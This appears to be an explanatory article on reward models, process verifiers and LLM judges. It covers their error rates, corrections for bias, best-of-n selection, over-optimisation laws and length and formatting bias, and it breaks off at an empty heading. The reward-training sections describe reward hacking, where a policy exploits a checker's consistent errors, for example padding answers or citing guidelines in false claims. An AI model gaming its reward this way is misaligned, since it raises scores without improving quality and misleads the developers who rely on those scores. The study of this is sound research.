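# Learned verifiers and language-model judges as checkers of model claims

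## What a learned checker is and how its errors are counted

A learned checker is a trained model whose output people or programs treat as a verdict on another model's answer. Developers use learned checkers to compare systems, choose among candidate answers and supply the reward for further training. They need them because no exact checker exists for much of what language models write. An exact checker is a procedure that settles correctness by rule, such as a unit test for a program, a match against a known answer or a formal proof checker.

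If a chatbot writes that the 10,000th prime number is 104,729, a few lines of code can confirm it in under a second. If it writes that someone on the blood thinner warfarin who starts a course of antibiotics should have their clotting checked early, the claim is just as definite, but nobody can write a program that settles it. A physician could judge it in a minute or two, but training can require a great many such verdicts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training a model on mathematics, and its heaviest setting drew 16 answers to each of 40,000 questions per round, which required 640,000 verdicts. No panel of physicians could keep up with a medical version of that, so developers have a model judge the answers instead.

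Exact checkers also make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes rule-based mathematics checkers that reject many valid answers because their matching rules are brittle, and LLM judges (language models prompted to assess answers) that give credit to wrong solutions. A test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of. A person can read and repair the rule behind an exact checker's mistake, but a learned checker's mistakes are encoded in its weights, and the main way to find them is to compare its verdicts with those of a source that people trust more.

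### Four kinds of learned checker

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its training data are usually pairs: annotators, or another model, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons, connects those choices to scores. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

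$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise $-\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$, averaged over all the pairs, which makes people's choices as probable as possible under the model.

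The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt would change nothing, so a score of 4.2 means little by itself and is not the probability that an answer is true. The formula also has no term for truth, so if annotators preferred a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, a reward model working as specified learns to rank the wrong one higher.

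A process verifier scores each step of a solution, usually by estimating how likely the step is to be correct. It scores steps separately because a flawed derivation can still reach the right answer. Getting a single verdict for the whole solution requires combining the step scores, for instance by multiplying them or taking the lowest.

An LLM judge is often a general-purpose model with no special training for the task. It receives written instructions, the question and one or more answers, and it writes text that a program parses to extract the verdict. The same model with different instructions is a different checker, with different error rates.

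A rubric grader is an LLM judge that receives a written list of criteria and gives a yes-or-no verdict on each. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, uses a rubric grader. Physicians wrote the criteria, and each has a weight in the final score. The grader does not see the weights, and some criteria are negative, so an answer loses points for meeting them (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*).

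### Judging formats and reference answers

Judges work in three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In direct scoring, it gives a single answer a numerical score. In rubric grading, it checks a single answer against a list of criteria.

Each format has a different weakness. A pairwise verdict can depend on which answer comes first, so Pombal and colleagues ran every comparison twice with the order swapped and recorded a tie when the two runs named different winners. Pairwise judging also produces a win rate, and a model can win most of its comparisons while both answers are wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, therefore distinguishes a win rate, which estimates how often a judge prefers one model, from grading each answer against a rubric or an answer key, which estimates how often the model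 is right. Direct scoring avoids the ordering problem, but two judges may use the same scale differently. Rubrics remove the scale but cannot catch a false statement that no criterion mentions.

Whether the judge has a reference answer probably matters more. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, gave 54 language models a question, a system's response and a reference answer, and asked whether the response matched the reference fully, partly or not at all. Half of the models agreed with human annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with one another, or more closely. The models' task, though, was to compare two texts. A judge without a reference has to work out what is true, and it may fail on the same questions as the answering model.

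Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight LLM judges on candidate solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. On average, the judges accepted 93.1% of the correct solutions and 50.7% of the wrong ones. The judges and tasks differ from those of Han and colleagues, so the results are only loosely comparable, but they differ in the expected direction. A rubric falls somewhere between the two cases, since good criteria give the grader some of an expert's knowledge.

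### True positives, false positives and kappa

Iyengar's two percentages are the basic measures of any checker that accepts or rejects answers. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the checker accepts. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The true-negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, which equals one minus the false-positive rate. For a rubric grader, the same rates apply to individual criteria, so the false-positive rate is the share of unmet criteria that the grader marks as met.

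None of these rates measures how likely an accepted claim is to be true. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of true claims and rejects 80% of false ones. If it reads 1,000 claims, of which 300 are true, it accepts 270 true claims and 140 false ones, so about 66% of the claims it accepts are true.

| | True claims | False claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 270 | 140 | 410 |
| Rejected | 30 | 560 | 590 |
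| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of true claims and rejects 80% of false ones. If it is given 1,000 claims, 300 of them true, it accepts 410, of which 270, or 66%, are true. That percentage depends heavily on the mix of claims. If 900 of the 1,000 were true, the same checker would accept 830, and 98% of those would be true. If only 30 were true, it would accept 221, and only 12% of those would be true. A checker's approval is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where right answers are rare.

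Overall agreement hides this. In the table, checker and truth agree on 830 claims out of 1,000. A useless checker that rejects everything would agree on 700. Cohen's kappa corrects for such cheap agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall rates of yes and no but assigned them at random. For the table, $P_o$ is 0.83 and $P_e$ is 0.41 × 0.30 + 0.59 × 0.70 = 0.536, which gives a kappa of 0.63. The checker that rejects everything has a kappa of zero. By the usual bands, which Han and colleagues also use, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". A checker can therefore have substantial agreement with the truth and still be wrong on a third of the claims it accepts.

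Han and colleagues prefer kappa to correlation because correlation is unaffected by a constant bias in the judge's scores. In their example, a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 with human scores but a kappa of only 0.45. Their human annotators also disagreed with one another, with an average kappa of 0.801, so a kappa of 1 may not be achievable for a judge.

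### Recovering the true share from the accepted share

Someone who sees only the checker's verdicts would report that 41% of the claims in the table are true, when the real figure is 30%. If the error rates are known, that mistake is easy to undo. Write $\theta$ for the true share, TPR and TNR for the true-positive and true-negative rates, and $p$ for the accepted share. The checker accepts most of the true claims and some of the false ones:

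$$p = \theta \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - \theta)(1 - \text{TNR})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1} = \frac{0.41 + 0.80 - 1}{0.90 + 0.80 - 1} = 0.30$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They also showed that the raw accepted share is too high when the true share of correct answers is below a certain point, because wrongly accepted answers then outnumber wrongly rejected ones, and too low when the true share is above it. For the checker in the table, that point is two thirds, so the raw share overstates the accuracy of models that are right less than two thirds of the time and understates the accuracy of models that are right more often.

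The error rates are usually estimated from a calibration set, which is a set of answers that both humans and the judge have assessed. Small calibration sets leave a lot of uncertainty. Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, using a tenth of the human-labelled pairs for calibration. The correction removed most of the bias, but the 95% confidence intervals for six models' win rates were still 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

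The denominator of the formula, TPR + TNR − 1, is called Youden's J. It equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so a perfect checker has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. The formula divides any mistake in its inputs by J, which makes the mistake only about 1.4 times as large when J is 0.70, as in the worked example, but ten times as large when J is 0.1.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction-handling AI agents in live use, points to a case where the formula doesn't help. Its judge caught roughly a fifth of the known fault patterns. If a judge that raises no false alarms reports no faults, the corrected estimate is zero, whether the judge catches a fifth of faults or nearly all of them. Only human labels can then put a limit on the true fault rate.

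A deeper problem is that a checker's error rates depend on the answers it reads. Lee and colleagues' correction still holds when the share of right answers differs between the calibration set and the new answers. But it requires that the rate at which the judge accepts right answers, and the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, each be the same in both sets.

Fiedler shows what can happen when a judge's J differs between the models being compared. He tested two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark whose correct answers are known. Measured against those answers, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a single shared set of error rates widened this false deficit to 33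 points, with a confidence interval well clear of zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

Stronger answering models can shift a checker's error rates systematically. Iyengar treated the original unit tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, as the checker and a much larger set of tests as the truth. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o, probably because a better programmer's mistakes are subtler. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models tested on MATH-500 passed wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models more often than wrong answers from the smaller one. Resetting the passing score for each Llama model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, removed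 the pattern. This requires knowing which answers are right, so new labels are needed every time the answering model changes.

### Measuring, selecting and rewarding

The least demanding use of a checker is to measure a model. The verdicts are averaged, and nobody acts on any single one. A wrong acceptance throws the total off by one, and a correction to the total may fix this.

Selection is harsher. In best-of-n selection, a model writes several answers to one question and the checker picks which of them to hand over. Iyengar derives the success rate when the system picks at random among accepted answers. Let $q$ be the chance that any one answer is right and FPR the false-positive rate. An answer is right and accepted with probability $a = \text{TPR} \cdot q$, and accepted at all with probability $s = a + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - q)$. With $N$ independent tries at a question,

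$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1 - s)^N\right)$$

In the worked example, where $q$ is 0.30, one try succeeds 27% of the time. This is slightly less than with no checker, because the checker sometimes rejects a right answer and there is no other answer to use. Four tries succeed 58% of the time and ten tries 66%. However many answers the model writes, the success rate can't exceed $a/s$, which is the same 66% as in the table. The chance that at least one of ten answers is right is 97%, so the checker's errors cause nearly all of the failures at ten tries.

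*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had found the same pattern in practice. When a reward model chose among sampled solutions, the success rate levelled off at around 100 samples, while the chance that at least one sample was correct kept rising past 95%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) added a penalty for each wrong answer that gets through, such as code that passes its tests but contains a subtle bug. The best number of samples was then small in many settings, and zero if the penalty was high enough.

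Adding judges helps only when their mistakes differ. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers in Iyengar's data were approved by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut wrong acceptances by a quarter.

Selecting solutions that pass a checker also yields a larger share of errors on harder problems. Rao and colleagues had a model write up to eight solutions per problem, accepted those whose final answer matched the key, and asked three mathematics PhDs to re-grade a sample of the accepted ones. The PhDs judged 28% of the accepted solutions to be false positives when the first two tries at a problem included both a pass and a fail. That share rose to 35% when no solution passed until the third or fourth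 try, and to 49% when none passed until the fifth to eighth. The checker was the same throughout, but the model made more lucky guesses and wrote fewer sound solutions on the harder problems. Two LLM judges re-graded solutions from the same groups and flagged at most half the share that the PhDs did. In the hardest group, they flagged 24% and 13%, compared with the PhDs' 49%. Only one PhD graded each solution, so the exact percentages depend partly on individual judgement, though the rise from group to group is steep.

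The most demanding use of a checker is to reward a policy, the model being trained. The checker scores the policy's answers, training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. There is a reasonable argument that imperfect checkers are good enough for this. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model of group-normalised training, in which an answer's reward counts relative to other answers to the same prompt. In that model, the sign of Youden's J determines the outcome. If the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the share of right answers rises towards 100%; if it accepts both equally often, the policy drifts; if it accepts wrong answers more often, the policy gets steadily worse. The checker in the table has a J of 0.70, well above the threshold of zero.

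Experiments with added noise support the same conclusion. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on programming tasks with set rates of false positives and false negatives. Peak performance was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%, where the verdict is random. Performance fell only about 11 points between the 5% and 50% settings, which leaves little room to detect harm from moderate noise. The experiment also used only one random seed.

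Unlike random noise, a real checker's errors can follow a pattern that the policy could learn, because the checker tends to accept the same sort of wrong answer repeatedly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on a real test suite that let some wrong programs through. Reassuringly, overall performance on held-out tasks stayed within a margin that the researchers had fixed in advance. However, close to half of the reward given through the leaks went to programs with real bugs, and those rewards clustered on tasks that could have been identified beforehand. Three unrelated models already produced the same characteristic wrong programs before any training, so a policy could be rewarded for them without first learning from the suite to write them.

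Suppose most of the 140 false claims that the checker in the table accepts cite a clinical guideline by name. In measurement, the 140 claims are errors among 1,000, and in best-of-n selection they are a third of what the user receives. In training, the policy gets more reward when it cites a guideline, so it begins to cite guidelines in both true and false answers. The false-positive rate, originally measured at 20%, then rises because the answers are no longer the ones on which it was measured. Raising the checker's score this way, without improving what the score was meant to measure, is called reward hacking. It doesn't require intent, only a checker with a consistent error and enough training for the policy to find it. Past some point, true quality can fall while the score is still rising.

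## Length: reward models and judges that favour longer answers

Giving credit for length itself is one of the most studied consistent errors that a policy can exploit. A model can make an answer longer much more easily than it can make it more accurate. But longer answers are often better, because they have room for more information, so a checker that gives them somewhat higher scores isn't obviously wrong.

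### How length enters a reward model

Reward models learn from pairs of answers, and in many datasets the longer answer is preferred slightly more often. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this preference in three training sets. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs from WebGPT, where people compared long answers to open-ended questions, and in 59.6% of pairs from the technical forum Stack Exchange, where upvotes determined which answer was preferred. The figure was 63.1% for RLCD, a set of dialogues in which a model was prompted to write a good answer and a bad one for each pair.

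Under the Bradley-Terry loss, even a slight preference for longer answers in the training data produces a difference in score. If a reward model's only information about two answers were which was longer, it would minimise its loss on the WebGPT pairs by giving the longer answer a 55.7% chance of being preferred. This requires a score gap of log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23. On RLCD the gap would be 0.54.

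Other features did not mask this small effect in real reward models, even though those models score the whole text. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 for the WebGPT reward model, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD.

Singhal and colleagues looked for the reason by tracking each training pair's score gap during training. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, meaning the reward model never learned to tell the two answers apart. It grew confident mostly on pairs where annotators had chosen the longer answer. In the overwhelming majority of its confident mistakes, it chose the longer answer. Length is easy to learn, unlike most other signs of quality, so a few easy pairs probably had an outsized effect on the scores. The finished WebGPT reward model correctly predicted 61.5% of held-out choices, not much better than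 always picking the longer answer.

The obvious remedy is to balance the data by dropping pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often at every difference in length. This worked well on only one of the three datasets. On WebGPT, the accuracy of the reward model trained on balanced data fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62. On Stack Exchange, the correlation disappeared. A policy trained against that reward model wrote shorter answers than it had before training, yet won 57% of comparisons with a policy trained in the standard way.

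### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues then used the standard reward models to train policies based on Llama-7B, a small open model, with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

*A Long Way to Go* separated the effect of length on reward from other improvements by sorting answers into 20-token bands and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. If training had improved answers of every length, most of the total gain would have appeared within the bands. The share that did was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. A second WebGPT run, which penalised the model more heavily for moving away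 from its starting point, put the share at 15%. The Stack Exchange answers were already near the length limit when training began, which left less room to gain reward by writing more.

Another experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded the policy only for getting close to a target length. Policies trained this way won 56% of comparisons against the untrained model on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

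The verdicts in those comparisons came from language models that imitate human annotators and may favour length themselves, but that bias can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the length-only policy did nearly as well as the standard policy with answers about half as long, at 118 tokens on average. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write longer answers. A crude formula could replace most of what the reward models had learned, but the policies did improve in some way by the annotators' standard.

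### The over-optimisation law

Measuring how true quality changes as the reward rises takes many trusted verdicts, and human verdicts are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a second reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. They used 90,000 of these labels to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer without human labelling, they could track both scores throughout the optimisation.

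They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which describes how far a policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. A KL of 4 means that a typical answer is now about $e^4$, or 55, times as probable as before. For best-of-n selection it has a simple formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

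$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning. The score starts at zero for the untrained policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it back down. Each method has its own coefficients, and they depend on the proxy's size and the amount of training data. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to zero, where its slope becomes infinite.

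Setting $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.25, which are round numbers chosen to show the shape rather than fitted values, gives this curve for best-of-n:

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, or about 150 samples. By 60,000 samples, the chosen answer is only about as good as one chosen from four. The proxy's score rises roughly in line with $d$ throughout the table, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it also predicted the results at up to 60,000.

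The fall in true quality needs errors that get worse as answers move away from the ones the reward model learned from. If the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, true quality would rise more slowly than the score but keep rising, because selecting high scores would select partly for quality and partly for luck. If quality and noise varied equally, half of any gain in the score would be real. Gao and colleagues use length as their example of errors that get worse. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds. The researchers had seen trained policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

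Larger reward models and more training data both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain grows roughly as

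$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

The smaller of the two sets the limit. If the KL budget is too small, the policy cannot use everything the reward model has learned from the comparisons, and if it is too large, the policy starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, going from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 25%. The theory behind the formula also treats the quality of each answer as an independent random draw, so it leaves out shared features like length, which can mislead a reward model about thousands of answers at once.

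Labels on the current policy's answers may help more than a larger number of labels on older answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that training a new reward model on the current policy's answers at $k$ evenly spaced points adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. This helps because each new reward model learns from the kind of answer it will score next.

These experiments use a reward model's score as the measure of true quality. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", the right answer, which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 samples, the proxy picked a sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. Individual prompts are much noisier than the averages behind the curves,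 but the example shows that the fall in the curves reflects only the loss of quality that the gold model can detect, and that any mistake shared by both models would look like improvement.

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula was also a good fit for policies trained directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4 judging quality. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. This may be because a policy that can no longer gain from length exploits other errors instead.

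### Length-controlled win rates

LLM judges can favour length without any training on preference pairs for the task. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, has a GPT-4 judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that asking a model for more or less detail could greatly change its win rate. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

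Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model preferred}) = g\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right) + \psi\gamma_x\right), \qquad g(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The first term, $\theta$, is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the second term, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out, so the hundredth extra sentence changes the term much less than the first. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, which is the same for every model, and $\psi$ describes how the model's advantage varies with difficulty. Dubois and colleagues calculate the corrected win rate by setting the length term to zero, keeping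 the other two terms at their fitted values, and averaging over the instructions.

Suppose that a model has no real advantage, its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and $\phi$ is 0.6. The length term is then 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.46, and the judge prefers the model 61% of the time. Removing the term lowers this to 50%.

After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where internet users vote on the answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That comparison covers 38 models, and the improvement narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The higher correlation also shows only that AlpacaEval's rankings are closer to those from the votes, and those voters may be swayed by appearances too.

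The length correction created a new way to inflate the win rate. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only strong answers that were close to the baseline in length. The regression attributed the losses to the short length of the answers and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

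### When a longer answer deserves its higher score

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that much of the credit a judge gives for length is not a mistake, although setting the length difference to zero treats all of it as one. They split the quality behind a win rate into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability is how acceptable the answer is regardless of its length, and covers correctness, consistency and lack of toxic language. Information mass is how much information the answer contains, measured by its conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

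In tests with a GPT-4 judge, repeating a GPT-4 answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the repeated version lost to the original more often than it won. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost, while answers that covered the question more fully won. So the judge in these tests was responding mainly to content, and it favoured longer answers largely because they tended to contain more of it.

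They also asked people to judge the same sort of comparison, in which GPT-4, prompted in different ways, competed against its own ordinary answers:

| Prompt | Human win rate | Judge's win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

People disliked the concise answers even more than the judge did, and the length-controlled figures were further from the human ones in every row. This is compatible with the improvement that Dubois and colleagues found, because the two tests measure different things. Chatbot Arena ranks different models, whose typical answer length may partly be a stylistic effect of training. Hu and colleagues compared one model's answers under different instructions, where a shorter answer usually leaves something out. A length correction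 can therefore improve the ranking of models and still misjudge what a particular answer lost by being short.

They instead compare each answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word band, which brought the judge within about one percentage point of the human verdicts. They used this method to re-examine three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model, after direct training on preference pairs. The training made answers about 40% longer, but between two thirds and five sixths of the gain in win rate remained when the reference answers were of similar length. This is much more encouraging than the 2% on WebGPT, although the training method, models and measure of success all differ.

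Hu and colleagues also ran ten reward models on GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest, with averages of 4.1 for detailed, 3.2 for ordinary and 1.2 for concise. Hu and colleagues call this length bias, but their human judges ranked the answers in the same order, so the ranking alone doesn't show that the reward models were wrong. The pasted and padded answers would have been a better test of the reward models than the detailed ones.

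Information mass doesn't measure truth, because an invented detail adds as much to it as a real one. Each extra claim is also another chance to be wrong. If every claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, an answer with five claims is entirely correct 77% of the time, and one with fifteen only 46%. The longer answer may still be more useful, and it deserves a higher score if its additions are true and relevant, but a judge that doesn't check them will reward it either way. Training against rubrics can also produce longer answers with more claims.

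### Length and formatting in judges from 2025

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five more recent judges on pairs built to separate padding from substance. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, averaging 178 words instead of 64. The expansion was meant to add no facts, so the right verdict was a tie. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was better. A judge that relies only on length would choose the longer answer in both sets, while one that assesses content would choose it only in the second.

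All five judges passed the second test, choosing the complete answer in at least 22 of the 25 pairs. They differed on the padded pairs. Soumik's score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter, so zero means no preference. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12.

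The study's corrected results contradict one of its summary claims, that all the judges prefer conciseness. The model that wrote the expansions produced a shorter text in 16 of the 50 pairs, and the original scoring went by an answer's position in the pair rather than its length. Scoring by word count reversed the finding for three of the five judges. The evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers is also weak, since −0.12 is a difference of six verdicts in 50, which could easily be chance unless Claude called nearly every pair a tie. The preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to dismiss as chance. However, a single model wrote all the expansions, and nobody checked whether people would have called these pairs ties.

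Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama. When the judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type), their preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Soumik showed each pair in both orders, so position cannot explain the result. The judges may have preferred markdown because it is easier to read, and their preference was strongest on mathematics and factual questions and weakest on creative writing, where headings and lists help least. However, on a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough, because one of the people was Soumik and the two agreed on only about half of the pairs.

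Position mattered much less. When the two answers were identical, no judge's preference for one slot exceeded 0.04. The order could still change the verdict when the decision between two different answers was close. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ties rose from 3% to 14% when a pair was counted as a tie if its verdict changed with the order.

The study mainly compared corrections, and the one that performed best on ordinary questions combined several of them. The judge scores each answer against five criteria, reasoning step by step, and repeats this with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts conflict, the result is a tie. The table shows how this combined correction affected the judge's preference for padding and its agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench and LLMBar. MT-Bench contains ordinary chatbot questions, and LLMBar contains pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial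 appeal.

| Judge | Padding preference, plain prompt | Padding preference, combined | MT-Bench agreement, plain → combined | LLMBar agreement, plain → combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0% → 65.5% | 83.5% → 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 74.0% → 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 65.0% → 65.7% | 73.4% → 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 65.0% → 69.5% | 66.5% → 53.5% |
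| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 63.5% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 81.0% |

The combined method improved agreement with people on MT-Bench for most of the judges, but it made four of the five favour the padded answer more, including the two that had shown no clear preference for it. A plausible reason is that its criteria include "completeness", which may lead judges to reward extra text. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better, the method lowered agreement for three judges, partly because it turns conflicting verdicts into ties and so discards correct ones. Step-by-step reasoning alone did better there and raised Claude's agreement from 74% to 87%. None of the corrections reduced the preference for length in all five judges.

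Some newer judges still have the bias. Of these five, which Soumik ran between April and June 2025, three favoured padding under a plain prompt, and the other two began to lean that way under a more elaborate one. The ten reward models that Hu and colleagues ran date from 2024 or earlier, and their scores don't separate padding from useful detail, so it is uncertain whether current reward models favour length alone. A developer can test this with little effort by padding a few hundred answers of known quality and checking whether their scores rise.

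## Confident and agreeable wording

The effect of confident wording is easier to isolate than the effect of length, because a few words can change how confident an answer sounds, while padding rewrites much of the answer and may change more than its length. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, a model might reply "The answer is Canberra" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra." Both replies name the right city, so a checker that accepts one and rejects the other is responding to the wording rather than the claim.

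A lower score for the hedged reply isn't necessarily a mistake. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose that a reward model capable of the task should rank four versions of an answer in this order:

$$\text{right, flat} \;\geq\; \text{right, hedged} \;\geq\; \text{wrong, hedged} \;\geq\; \text{wrong, flat}$$

Stating an answer without hedging makes it more useful if it is right and more misleading if it is wrong. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, the worst error a checker can make here is to score "I think the answer is Canberra" below "The answer is Sydney".

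### Adding hedges to right and wrong answers

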